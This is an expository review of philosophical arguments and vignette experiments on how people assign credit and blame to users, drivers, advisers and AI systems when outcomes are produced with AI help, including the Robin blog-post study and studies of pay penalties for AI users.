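# How People Assign Credit and Blame for Outcomes Produced Jointly with AI

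## The claim that AI use lowers credit but not blame

In 2023 a group of ethicists and other scholars proposed that using artificial intelligence (AI) lowers the credit a person gets for good outcomes but not the blame for bad ones. This hypothesis is called the credit–blame asymmetry. Credit is the positive recognition that others think a person deserves for a good outcome, and blame is the negative moral judgment they think a person or system deserves for a bad one. Psychologists and philosophers studied both long before AI systems could write, mostly in cases where people acted without their help.

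Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) use a simple case in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*. Robin types some short prompts into a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT, skims the blog post it generates, and puts the post online. In one version, the post is full of useful information and helps many readers; in the other, it is full of disinformation and harms them. How much credit does Robin deserve in the first version, and how much blame in the second? Would either answer change if Robin had written the post by hand?

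### Kinds of responsibility and who can bear them

Robin could be "responsible" for the post in several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An actor is causally responsible for an event if the actor was a cause of it, though not necessarily the main one. The paper's test is whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the event. Robin meets this test, and so do the model and the company that trained it. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In negligence law, for instance, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within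 the scope of the duty. A misled reader might be unable to show that Robin owed them a duty of care, however much blame Robin deserves.

Moral responsibility, the remaining sense, has two layers in their scheme. If Robin acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, it is fair to ask Robin for reasons. If Robin also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another, Robin deserves blame, such as resentment or demands for an apology.

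Answerability, which means being the person who must give the reasons, is closer to the first. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship, describes it for a writer as defending the work, responding to challenges, and revising or retracting the content where necessary. Robin is answerable for both the helpful post and the harmful one. A person can also be answerable for a harm and, after giving their reasons, turn out to deserve no blame.

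Robin is the user, the person who instructs the AI or acts on its output. If an editor had been employed to approve the post, the editor would be an overseer, someone whose job is to check what an AI does. The developer is the organisation that built the system, and the deployer is the organisation that put it into service. The other parties are the AI itself and the victim, whom observers may fault for believing what they read. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, covers fault by an AI system, its user, its deployer and the victim.

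Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot bear legal responsibility because no legal system recognises it as a person, and it cannot bear moral responsibility because it cannot choose to act differently. Their argument is about who ought to be blamed. Ordinary people may still blame the machine, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### The argument

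The hypothesis comes from Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, a short comment by fourteen authors in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Earlier writers had worried mainly about responsibility gaps, harms caused through an AI for which nobody can fairly take the blame. The comment adds the question of who can take credit when the output is good. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

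1. To deserve credit for a good outcome, a person must put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice.
2. An LLM lets a user bring about good outcomes with little of any of these.
3. So the user deserves less credit than someone who produced the same thing unaided.
4. To deserve blame for a bad outcome, a person need only have been reckless or negligent. Intention is not required.
5. Putting text to use without proper care is no less careless because an LLM wrote the text.
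6. So the user's blame stays where it was.

Step 5 is more assumed than argued. The published version of *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* summarizes the result in one sentence: people who use generative AI must meet a higher standard to earn credit, while the standards for blaming them do not change. Porsdam Mann and colleagues infer that work with LLMs may leave achievement gaps, which are valuable results for which no person can claim credit.

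This argument is about how much credit and blame people deserve, and it could be right or wrong regardless of how the public actually assigns them. Earp and colleagues later turned it into a prediction about ordinary people's judgments.

The claim about credit relies on step 1, for which the comment cites *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement* (Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt, 2019), a paper about technologies that make people keener to work. But in that paper, praise depends on how voluntarily and how strongly a person pursues a valuable end, how valuable the end is, and what burdens the person bears in pursuing it. Effort is only one of these burdens, and an enhancement reduces praise only where it reduces the net burden. The drop in Robin's credit should then depend on what Robin did with the time saved. A user who spends a week testing an AI's draft against the sources has taken on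 a new burden, and may deserve as much credit as someone who wrote without help.

Douglas (2018), in *Enhancement and desert*, doubts the underlying intuition. In the paper's example, Acheson and Baird win places on a doctoral programme with the two best examination scores, but Acheson took a drug that sharpens concentration and Baird did not. Many people feel that Acheson deserves a place less than Baird does. Douglas examines three arguments for that feeling and finds that each either holds only in special circumstances or needs assumptions that make its conclusion much less interesting. The parallel with AI is loose, because Acheson still does all the work after taking the drug, whereas an LLM writes the sentences. A defender of step 3 can therefore point to Robin's smaller share of the work as well as to how easy it was.

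### How people arrive at blame

Whether AI use lowers blame depends on how people judge blame. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes this process in its Path Model. An observer first notices an event that violates a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If an agent did, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally. For an intentional act, the observer considers the agent's reasons and assigns light blame if they justify the act and heavy blame if they do not. For an unintentional one, the observer considers whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the event as well as being physically able to stop it. By default, people follow this order, but they skip ahead when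 they already know an answer.

Suppose Robin did not mean to mislead anyone with the harmful post. The AI's share in causing the harm does not clear Robin of blame at the causal step, because in the Path Model even a modest causal contribution is enough for the observer to move on to the next question. Blame then depends on Robin's obligation and capacity to prevent the harm, and AI use can affect both.

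AI use can lower blame by reducing a person's capacity to foresee harm. Suppose the model generated a false statistic so plausible that a careful check against the standard references would not have exposed it. If Robin checked, found nothing wrong, and published, Robin could hardly have foreseen the harm and should be blamed less. But Goodrich, in a paper on unwitting wrongs, defends the view that people can be culpable to some degree for such wrongs when they are culpable for the earlier act that left them ignorant. Skimming instead of checking looks like an act of that sort. The asymmetry argument therefore fits a Robin who skims much better than one who checks.

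AI use can raise blame by creating a duty to take extra care. Malle and colleagues note that knowing about a risk can create such a duty, and anyone who knows that LLMs make things up knows about a risk. Porsdam Mann and colleagues come close to this view when they advise people who vet text to pay extra attention if an LLM generated it, because the models cannot assess the quality of the information they use. In the University of Oxford (2023) announcement of the comment, co-author Julian Koplin likewise called for holding people accountable for the accuracy of the LLM text they use. If AI text calls for extra care, a user who gives it only ordinary care falls further short than someone who gives ordinary care to their own text. That is a reason to expect more blame, which is hard to reconcile with a standard that is supposed to stay the same.

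There is also a psychological reason. Malle and colleagues describe an experiment in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts. With AI output, everybody can see that Robin neglected an available precaution, checking the output. Malle and colleagues also report that people in higher positions attract more blame because they have stronger obligations to prevent harm. An overseer, whose whole job is to prevent harm, may therefore attract more blame than Robin, although they admit that direct evidence on obligation is sparse.

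The argument relies on carelessness, so it doesn't cover deliberate harm. Bigman and Tamir (2016), in *The road to heaven is paved with effort*, found that people judged immoral agents more harshly, and moral agents more favourably, when the agents seemed to have put more effort into the act. Observers took effort as a sign of how much the goal mattered to the person. By that logic, a propagandist who generates a false article with one prompt might get slightly less blame than one who spent days writing it, and AI use would then lower blame as well as credit.

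We should therefore expect blame to stay the same when the user was plainly careless and the AI changed neither what the user ought to have done nor what the user could have known, but the argument does not guarantee this in every case. Blame may also change as the technology improves. As systems make fewer mistakes, each remaining mistake becomes harder to foresee, and it becomes harder to demand that users check everything.

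### Praise and blame without AI

Some of the asymmetry may have nothing to do with AI. In *Asymmetric morality*, Guglielmo and Malle (2019) asked people to judge good and bad acts, matched so that the good ones were as good as the bad ones were bad. In one set, a character named Tracy decided either to steal from a children's charity or to donate to one. Across seven samples, blame exceeded praise by an average of 0.34 standard deviations (Cohen's d). But one study found a clear gap, another found almost none, and a third found a reliable gap only when participants answered one kind of question throughout.

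Besides differing in size, praise and blame are based on different information, according to *A Theory of Moral Praise* (Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro, 2020), a review of 22 papers. Blame depends fairly closely on causation, intention and the amount of harm. Praise depends less on these and more on what the act reveals about the person, above all their motive, but also their effort and sacrifice. Anderson and colleagues think this is because wrongful blame can end a relationship or provoke retaliation, while misplaced praise does little damage. They also describe the side-effect effect, in which people tend to call a bad side effect intentional even when the story states that the agent did not intend it, but are much less inclined to do so when the side effect is good.

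These findings give some independent support to the claim that AI use lowers credit. If praise depends on effort and personal sacrifice, a tool that removes them should reduce it. *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise* (Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey, 2003) found that people blamed an agent less for a bad act done on impulse but praised an agent no less for a good one. A loss of deliberate control, then, does not by itself reduce praise. If Robin loses credit, reduced effort is a more likely reason than reduced control.

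*Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024) reports studies in which participants thought that actions beyond the call of duty deserved more praise than dutiful ones. Checking a text before publishing it is a duty, so neglecting it invites blame, but doing it is only what others expect.

All this may not carry over to AI, because Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro wrote only about moral praise and deliberately set aside praise for achievement, such as success in school or sport. Robin could earn moral praise for helping readers with the post, or achievement praise for writing it well. Porsdam Mann and colleagues' premise about effort and talent seems to be mostly about achievement praise.

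### Three claims and the comparison that tests the hypothesis

Writers on the subject often run together three claims:

- **(a)** Blame for harm exceeds credit for benefit.
- **(b)** AI use lowers the user's credit but leaves the user's blame unchanged.
- **(c)** The AI itself receives more credit than blame.

Only (b) is the credit–blame asymmetry. Claim (a) is what Guglielmo and Malle found, on average, in studies that did not involve AI. Earp and colleagues nonetheless described a result of type (a) as consistent with the asymmetry. In every condition, including the one without AI, Robin received more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one. They then warned that they had measured credit and blame on different scales, which makes the comparison doubtful. The more basic problem is that the gap also appears without AI, so it is not evidence of what AI does.

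*What Makes Creation Human?* conflates (b) and (c) by attributing to the 2023 comment the idea that users share credit with the system but keep all the blame. In that comment, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued only that the user has done too little to earn full credit. The credit the user loses might go to the AI, its developer, the people whose writing trained it, or nobody. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, calls the argument influential and concludes from it that growing reliance on AI means more potential blame and less potential praise. The claim that blame increases is stronger than the claim that it stays the same, unless Klenk means only that people who use AI more often will risk blame more often.

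Some invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 show how (a) and (b) come apart.

| Credit without AI | Credit with AI | Blame without AI | Blame with AI | Claim (a) | Claim (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 | true | false |
| 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | false | true |
| 60 | 40 | 80 | 70 | true | false |
| 60 | 40 | 80 | 80 | true | true |

A test of (b) therefore needs all four numbers. The researcher compares credit with and without AI for the same good outcome, and blame with and without AI for the same bad one. If (b) is true, credit should be lower with AI, which is the credit discount, and blame should be the same. In the third row, credit drops by 20 points and blame by only 10, but (b) is still false because blame fell too. Testing (c) requires a separate question about how much credit and blame the AI deserves.

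### Reading a vignette experiment

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read versions of a short story that differ in one respect and then give their judgments. Earp and colleagues wrote six versions of the Robin story, combining two outcomes with three ways of producing the post: a standard LLM, an LLM further trained on Robin's own writing, and no LLM. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it"). Each participant read only one version, so they could not adjust their answers to look consistent across versions.

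The version without an LLM is the control condition, but it differs from the other versions in more than the absence of AI. Robin skims the post before publishing in all six versions, but in the control Robin has also written it by hand from information on the internet. A person who writes a text knows what is in it in a way that a person who only skims it may not, so a difference in blame could reflect either the AI or what readers suppose Robin knew. The wording of the scale also matters, because "All of it" encourages participants to think of credit as something to divide, and the mention of an LLM gives them another party to divide it with.

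Effect sizes make studies with different scales comparable. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Among the British participants, average credit was 18.5 points lower with the standard LLM than in the control condition, with d = 0.74, so the ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means about 77 in 100 people in the control group gave more credit than the average person in the LLM group. The equivalent figure for the difference between blame and praise, where d was 0.34, is about 63 in 100. It would be 50 if there were no difference. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

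The 95% confidence interval around Guglielmo and Malle's 0.34 runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so their data fit a negligible gap about as well as a moderately large one. This uncertainty matters most for the blame half of claim (b), which predicts no change, because a statistically nonsignificant result does not establish that blame stayed the same. After exclusions, the British sample had 448 people, or about 75 in each of six versions. With groups of that size, the confidence interval around d extends roughly 0.3 in each direction, so an experiment on that scale could miss a small rise or fall in blame. Measured blame also has little room to rise if it is already near the top of the scale in the control condition.

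## Experiments that compare good and bad outcomes

The experiment about Robin's blog post is the most direct test of claim (b), because it measures credit and blame with and without AI. Earp and colleagues ran it between July and September 2023 and analysed answers from 1,802 people: 463 in the United States, 448 in the United Kingdom, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore. Those who got a version with an LLM first read a short explanation that introduced ChatGPT as a new technology and described how such models generate text.

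In the helpful version, participants imagined that the post did a great deal of good, then said how much credit Robin deserved for that benefit. Earp and colleagues therefore measured credit for helping readers, whereas the asymmetry argument mostly concerns credit for writing well.

They registered two predictions before collecting the data, and both compared one kind of LLM with another. They registered no prediction about using an LLM versus writing by hand, which is the comparison claim (b) depends on, so that part of the analysis is exploratory.

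### Credit and blame with a standard model

The table gives the change in Robin's average rating, on the scale from 0 to 100, when Robin used a standard LLM instead of writing the post by hand. The 95% intervals are calculated from the differences and test statistics that Earp and colleagues report. Singapore is missing because the researchers discarded its control groups after a programming error showed them the information about LLMs before they rated Robin.

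| Country | Change in credit | 95% interval | Change in blame | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −27 to −10 | +11.4 | +6 to +17 |
| United States | −24.7 | −33 to −16 | +5.5 | 0 to +11 |
| China | −11.8 | −17 to −6 | −3.1 | −7 to +1 |

The results supported the part of the claim about credit. Credit fell in all three countries, with effect sizes from 0.59 in China to 0.96 in the United States, and none of the intervals comes close to zero.

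In the United Kingdom, blame rose by 11.4 points (d = 0.67), an effect almost as large as the drop in credit there. Strictly, this contradicts claim (b), but in the direction that is worse for the user, because British participants gave Robin less credit for success and more blame for failure. Earp and colleagues had not expected this and have no data that explain it. They suggest that people may trace a bad post to errors in Robin's own past writing, but that could apply only to a model trained on that writing, and blame also rose with the standard model. A duty to take extra care with AI text would explain the increase with both models.

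In the United States the rise of 5.5 points was not significant (p = 0.128). That p-value is corrected for making three comparisons, and without the correction it would be about 0.04. In China blame fell slightly, by an amount well within the range of chance.

Neither result shows that blame stayed the same. A rise of 5 points in the United States or a fall of 5 points in China remains possible, and a change of that size could matter to some readers. Averaging the countries does not help, because British and Chinese participants did respond differently. Their changes were 14.5 points apart, about four times the standard error of that difference. Culture is one possible reason, but the survey language and recruitment platform also differed.

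The weaker claim that using AI reduces a user's credit more than their blame fits the results from all three countries. Even in China, where blame fell, credit fell by 8.7 points more, with an interval from about 2 to 16. This comparison assumes that a point of credit is equivalent to a point of blame, which is uncertain because the two were measured on separate scales.

### Whether a ceiling could hide a rise in blame

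Earp and colleagues show the average blame ratings only in a chart and tabulate the differences between them, but those differences limit how close blame could have been to the top of the scale. British participants gave 13.2 points more blame when Robin used the model trained on Robin's writing than when Robin used no AI, so the British average without AI was at most 86.8 out of 100. In China, blame fell, and although a ceiling can shrink an increase, it cannot turn one into a decrease.

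In the United States, the true rise in blame may be larger than 5.5 points if many ratings were already near the top of the scale. The effect sizes imply that American blame ratings had a standard deviation of about 17 points, compared with about 26 for credit. The narrower spread could mean that blame ratings were crowded near the top, or that people agreed on a lower number. Average blame was also higher than average credit in every group, which is consistent with a ceiling effect but doesn't prove one. A better test would make Robin less careless, so that blame without AI started near the middle of the scale.

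### A model trained on Robin's own writing

Robin got more credit for the helpful post with the personalised LLM, which was trained on Robin's writing, than with the standard one, by 14.3 points in the United Kingdom and 17.6 in both the United States and Singapore. In China the increase was 5.1 points and not statistically significant.

Robin skimmed the post in both cases, so if people had counted only the effort that went into this post, Robin would have lost about the same amount of credit with either model. Apparently many participants also counted Robin's earlier work, or thought the content was more Robin's own. One American wrote of the standard model that "there was little thought or skill that originated from Robin". A British participant thought that someone whose work had trained the AI could "take a lot of credit for the output". Earp and colleagues offer such comments as illustrations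 and did not analyse them formally, and their design cannot separate the effects of effort and originality.

They also report that credit with the personalised model was not significantly below the control condition in any country, and conclude that Robin got about as much credit as for writing by hand. This conclusion is too strong, because a nonsignificant difference does not prove that credit was equal. Credit was lower with the personalised model in all three countries, by 4.2 points in the United Kingdom, 7.2 in the United States and 6.7 in China. The British data are compatible with a drop of 12 points and the American data with a drop of 15. The Chinese difference just missed significance after the correction for three comparisons (p = 0.058) and would have been clearly significant without it.

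The precision-weighted average of the three differences is a drop of 6.2 points, with an interval from about 2 to 10, so some loss of credit probably remains. Personalisation restored roughly three quarters of the lost credit in the United Kingdom and the United States, and less than half in China.

For the harmful post, the kind of model made no significant difference to blame in three of the four countries. Chinese participants gave 5.3 points more blame when the model was personalised, but the difference was no longer significant once Earp and colleagues controlled for people's experience with LLMs, worry about being replaced by AI and interest in new technology.

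### How far the Robin results reach

These results all come from one story about a user who only skims the post, which is the case that best suits the asymmetry argument. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." The experiment cannot show how people would judge a user who checked the text thoroughly and still missed an error.

It also has no version in which another person helps Robin. People may give less credit to anyone who had help, whether from a person or an AI.

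The researchers excluded 30% of participants in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 10% in China and, even after the loss of the control groups, 38% in Singapore. Most of these people had failed a question about how LLMs produce their output, so those who remained probably understood the technology better than the public. If more people failed the question in some versions than in others, the groups may no longer have been comparable, despite random assignment.

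Finally, participants answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release. People who have since used such tools every day may expect users to check the output more, or may no longer see AI help as a reason to withhold credit.

### Drivers and colleagues

The results differ when the person is not so obviously careless. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) told 746 people about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant that warns the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant is active in some versions and inactive in others, and the story ends with or without a crash. Participants then rated, from −100 to 100, how much they agreed that the driver was responsible and that the assistant was responsible.

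When the assistant was active, the driver's responsibility rating fell by 43 points if there was no crash and by 28 points if there was one, equivalent to about 21 and 14 points on a 100-point scale. Longin and colleagues report the same pattern for ratings of praise and blame. The driver therefore lost more credit than blame, but blame also fell, which is inconsistent with claim (b).

The AI reduced the driver's blame but not Robin's. The two stories differ in many ways, but a plausible reason is that Robin had plenty of time and skipped an obvious check, while a driver at a junction has only moments to decide and may seem entitled to rely on a system meant to help. In the terms of the Path Model, the driver had less capacity to prevent the harm.

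Longin and colleagues then ran a follow-up with 194 people, in which an ordinary warning system without AI replaced the assistant and the story always ended in a crash. They conclude that people shift responsibility away from the driver only when AI is involved. The evidence on the driver's rating is less clear. It fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was active, with an interval from 6 to 29, although the regression model behind their conclusion found no significant effect. That drop is not reliably smaller than the 28-point drop with the AI assistant. Ratings of the systems themselves differed more clearly. People rated an active AI 47 points more responsible for the crash than an inactive one, but they rated the ordinary system no more responsible when it was active.

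Magni and Tang (2026), in *The Bot Made Me Do It*, got yet another result when they compared ChatGPT with a human helper. They gave 341 business students in Singapore a spreadsheet from an imaginary colleague called Alex, who had had help with the calculations from either ChatGPT or a friend. The spreadsheet was either correct or full of obvious mistakes. The students held Alex more responsible after help from ChatGPT, with an average of 5.20 on a seven-point scale, than after help from the friend, with an average of 4.87 (d is about 0.3). This may be because the friend took some of the responsibility, not because ChatGPT increased Alex's. A version in which Alex worked alone would have shown which explanation was right.

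Magni and Tang conclude that using AI makes mistakes more damaging. They report no direct test of whether students gave Alex a worse evaluation for poor work done with ChatGPT than for poor work done with a friend. Instead, they argue that AI use went with more perceived responsibility, and that more perceived responsibility went with a wider gap between the evaluations of good and poor work. The second association does not support their conclusion very well, because the gap widened mostly through higher evaluations of good work. In their regression, each extra point of responsibility went with an evaluation 0.25 points higher when the work was good and 0.02 points lower when it was poor. If that pattern is real, it is close to the reverse of the credit–blame asymmetry.

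### How much credit and blame the AI gets

In the driving experiment, participants rated the active AI assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided the crash than when the crash happened (d = 1.64). Their ratings of the driver differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes. They rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant after a crash, but rated the two about equally when the driver avoided it. Longin and colleagues collected the answers about the two outcomes in separate stages, so they did not randomly assign people to an outcome, but that alone seems unlikely to explain an 86-point difference.

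This is a strong form of claim (c), and participants expressed it while also describing the assistant as a tool. Longin and colleagues point to research finding that people tend to see human advisers as having more control over good outcomes than bad ones. If this explains the result, the assistant gets more credit than blame because it gives advice, and a human passenger who called out a warning might be judged the same way.

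Something about machines may also reduce blame after real harm. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 Americans about an agent called Jarvis, who treats potato fields with a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. In some versions a dry season follows and many people fall ill, and in others heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. When the robot knew about the pollution, people blamed it less if the harm occurred than if the rain prevented it. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually blame a human more when the outcome is worse.

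The evidence for this comparison is thin, with about 43 people per version (p = 0.047, and p = 0.078 when the robot did not know). The evidence is stronger that the robot got less blame than the employee or the company whenever harm occurred. Participants also rated the robot as knowing less than the employee after real harm, even though the story stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution.

Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, and that they then hold the machine less accountable. This could explain why the assistant in the driving story got so little blame for the crash, since there was a human driver to blame. But the robot experiment supports at most the blame side of claim (c), because a lucky escape from pollution is not an achievement and participants did not rate how much credit the robot deserved.

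Two studies of bail decisions suggest that the pattern in claim (c) is not unique to AI. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports both studies, which used the cases of 100 real defendants from Florida who had been assessed by COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. In one study, 200 people evaluated advisers who told a judge whether to grant bail. In the other, 194 people evaluated whoever made the decision. Each participant saw eight cases, four with a human in the role and four with an AI.

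Lima and colleagues found that people blamed humans and AI systems to a similar degree, both as decision-makers and as advisers. People praised human decision-makers more than AI ones, by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, but praised human and AI advisers about equally. This does not contradict the driving experiment, in which the AI got a lot of credit for success, because Lima and colleagues compared an AI with a human in the same role, whereas claim (c) compares an AI's credit with its own blame. In their study, both the AI and the humans got more praise than blame, with average praise close to the neutral midpoint of the scale and average blame lower.

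Participants rated humans and AI systems one after another, so they may have tried to treat them alike, which would shrink any difference. In the first study, the user was a judge who always followed the advice, but nobody rated the judge, so the study can't show how people credit or blame the user.

The credit an AI gets for a success may also depend on its reputation. In the dissertation *AI in the Workplace*, Hudspeth (2025) asked 121 people with management experience to evaluate an employee who had used AI to write a product development plan. They first read news articles that presented AI as either reliable or unreliable, and then learned whether the plan had succeeded or failed. On a scale from 0 (entirely the AI) to 100 (entirely the employee), they placed a success at 52 if they had read that AI was reliable and at 65 if they had read that it was unreliable, but this difference was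 only marginally significant (p = 0.06). For failures, the articles made no significant difference.

If the result holds up, the credit discount should grow as people come to trust AI more. The managers also expected better work from an employee who used reliable AI, so that employee faced a higher standard and received a smaller share of the success. But evaluating a person is a separate judgement from attributing an outcome, and Hudspeth found that managers rated successful employees favourably whether they attributed the success to the employee or to the AI. Averaged over both kinds of article, managers attributed about 41% of a success and 48% of a failure to the AI. That runs against claim (c), though the sample is too small to establish a 7-point difference.

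An AI can also do visibly good work and get no credit for it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a semester's courses with a simulated academic adviser. In half the versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI to review the plan, or received an automatic warning from an AI monitoring the conversation. The final schedule was always correct.

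The mistake lowered participants' trust in the adviser and their willingness to consult the adviser again, even though it did no harm. Participants trusted an AI that caught the mistake no more than one that had no mistake to catch. The AI's involvement did not significantly change how much trust the adviser lost, although Kim and colleagues note that their sample was too small to rule out modest effects.

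However, trust is an expectation about future performance, while credit is recognition for something already done. The AI in this experiment was right every time it intervened, so participants who had expected it to work would have had no reason to trust it more afterwards, no matter how much credit they thought it deserved for that one correct intervention. Kim and colleagues infer that participants still held the adviser responsible, but acknowledge they did not measure responsibility directly.

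### Which claims the experiments support

Of these experiments, only the Robin and driving studies compare ratings of the same person with and without AI after both a good and a bad outcome, so they are the main evidence for or against claim (b).

| Study | (a) Blame exceeds credit | (b) AI use lowers credit but not blame | (c) The AI gets more credit than blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earp and colleagues | Supported, but on separate scales, and also true without AI | Credit fell in three countries; blame rose in the UK, unclear in the US and China | Not measured |
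| Longin and colleagues | Not supported: the driver was no more responsible for a crash than for avoiding one | Contradicted: the driver's blame fell too | Strongly supported |
| Magni and Tang | Not tested | No version without help; responsibility was higher with AI than with a friend | Not measured |
| Stuart and Kneer | No measure of credit | Not tested | Indirect support: low blame for a robot that causes harm |
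| Lima and colleagues | Not supported: praise was higher than blame | Not tested, because nobody rated the judge | Weak support, with the same pattern for humans |
| Hudspeth | Not tested | No version without AI | Not supported |
| Kim and colleagues | Not tested | No clear effect of AI on trust in the adviser | Not supported, but measured as trust |

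## Experiments on credit, pay and punishment

Participants who lowered Robin's credit gave up nothing and took nothing from a real person. Other researchers have tested whether people also hire AI users less often, pay them less, or give up their own money to punish them. Most of these experiments hold the quality of the work constant or don't specify how it turned out, so they examine the credit half of claim (b) in more depth but not the blame half.

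### Ratings of the worker

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and told them that another engineer had written it, either with AI or without. Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average.

A lower rating isn't necessarily unfair, because code written with AI help is weaker evidence of what the engineer can do alone. A sensible reviewer might therefore rate the engineer lower but the code just as highly. This doesn't explain why the penalty was larger for women and older workers, whose code was the same as everyone else's. Perhaps reviewers relied on stereotypes about who writes good code when they could learn less about the engineer from the code itself.

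*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which found that AI users both expect and receive lower ratings of their competence and motivation. In the second experiment, described in Dolan's *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025), 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than both other groups. The penalty did not change with the employee's age, gender or occupation, which conflicts with what Acar's team found among engineers.

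These ratings are only indirect evidence about credit, because competence and laziness are traits of a person. However, someone who looks lazy will probably get less credit.

In the third experiment, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others, acting as managers, chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on how well their choice performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick the candidate who never used it, while those who used it often were more likely to pick the daily user.

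In a poster on this work, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), Reif and colleagues describe the non-users as acting on negative assumptions about people who use AI. That interpretation is less certain because the managers who used AI made the opposite choice. Both groups may have trusted people who worked the way they did. The managers were also predicting future performance, not giving credit for past work.

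### How much the task matters

The penalty varies considerably with the task. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with 3,935 British participants on tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants saw people who used AI for the personal tasks as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when those people finished the text themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. Participants were far less critical of using AI for code and schedules.

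Reif and colleagues found something similar in their last experiment, in which 1,006 people evaluated candidates for either a manual task, such as handwriting notes, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty for using AI disappeared for the digital task, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to it.

These results make sense if people sometimes value effort for what it reveals. This fits the view of Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro that praise depends heavily on what an act reveals about a person. A wedding vow is partly evidence that the writer took trouble over it, and an AI-written vow doesn't provide that evidence, however good the words are. People don't usually look for signs of devotion in a schedule, but the engineers' ratings of one another show that people can also be judged less favorably for using AI in practical work.

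### Whether the work itself loses value

People might give AI users less credit because they think AI produces worse work. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested whether readers rate fiction lower when they believe AI wrote it. Anthropic's Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words, and the researchers attributed each to a human writer called J. Taylor, to Claude, or to no one. After exclusions, the sample was 254 Americans, who each rated one story for creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend it.

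Readers typically guessed that a story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as written by a human, and 6 minutes when it was labeled as written by AI (both figures are geometric means). Their ratings of the stories differed little, averaging 4.72 on a seven-point scale with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no author given.

The gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.14 standard deviations. With around 80 readers per label, the data are consistent with anything from a slight preference for the AI label to a penalty against it of about 0.45 standard deviations, so Todasco and Cesare could easily have missed a modest penalty. They also found that readers who guessed a longer writing time enjoyed the story more, with a correlation of 0.37 among those who saw the AI label. This correlation does not establish that perceived effort makes a story more enjoyable,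 because readers who enjoy a story may conclude that it took a long time to write.

The label named the AI as the author, so readers had no human user to credit, and the experiment concerns the value of the work. It suggests that people could give an AI user less credit without valuing the text any less. It also suggests that people assume very little effort went into a text they are told an AI wrote.

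### Pay

In *The AI Penalization Effect*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) asked people how much to pay a worker. In their first study, participants offered an average of $33 to a worker who had used AI and $47 to one who had not, a 30% reduction. They found the same tendency throughout 11 studies with 3,846 people. An expanded version, *The AI Penalty* (2026), brings the total to 13 studies and 4,956 people. Participants reduced pay across different tasks, kinds of worker and forms of payment, and their beliefs about the quality of the output did not account for the reductions.

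Most of these payments were hypothetical, so a low figure did not reduce anyone's pay. In two of the studies, however, participants set real bonuses for gig workers and again gave less to those who had used AI.

The 2025 version of the paper explains the pay cuts by participants' view that AI users deserved less credit. The 2026 version names two more specific judgments, perceived effort and perceived agency, where agency means how far the worker is the original source of the core intellectual or creative contribution. The explanations are compatible, since people may think a worker deserves less credit because the worker tried less hard and originated less.

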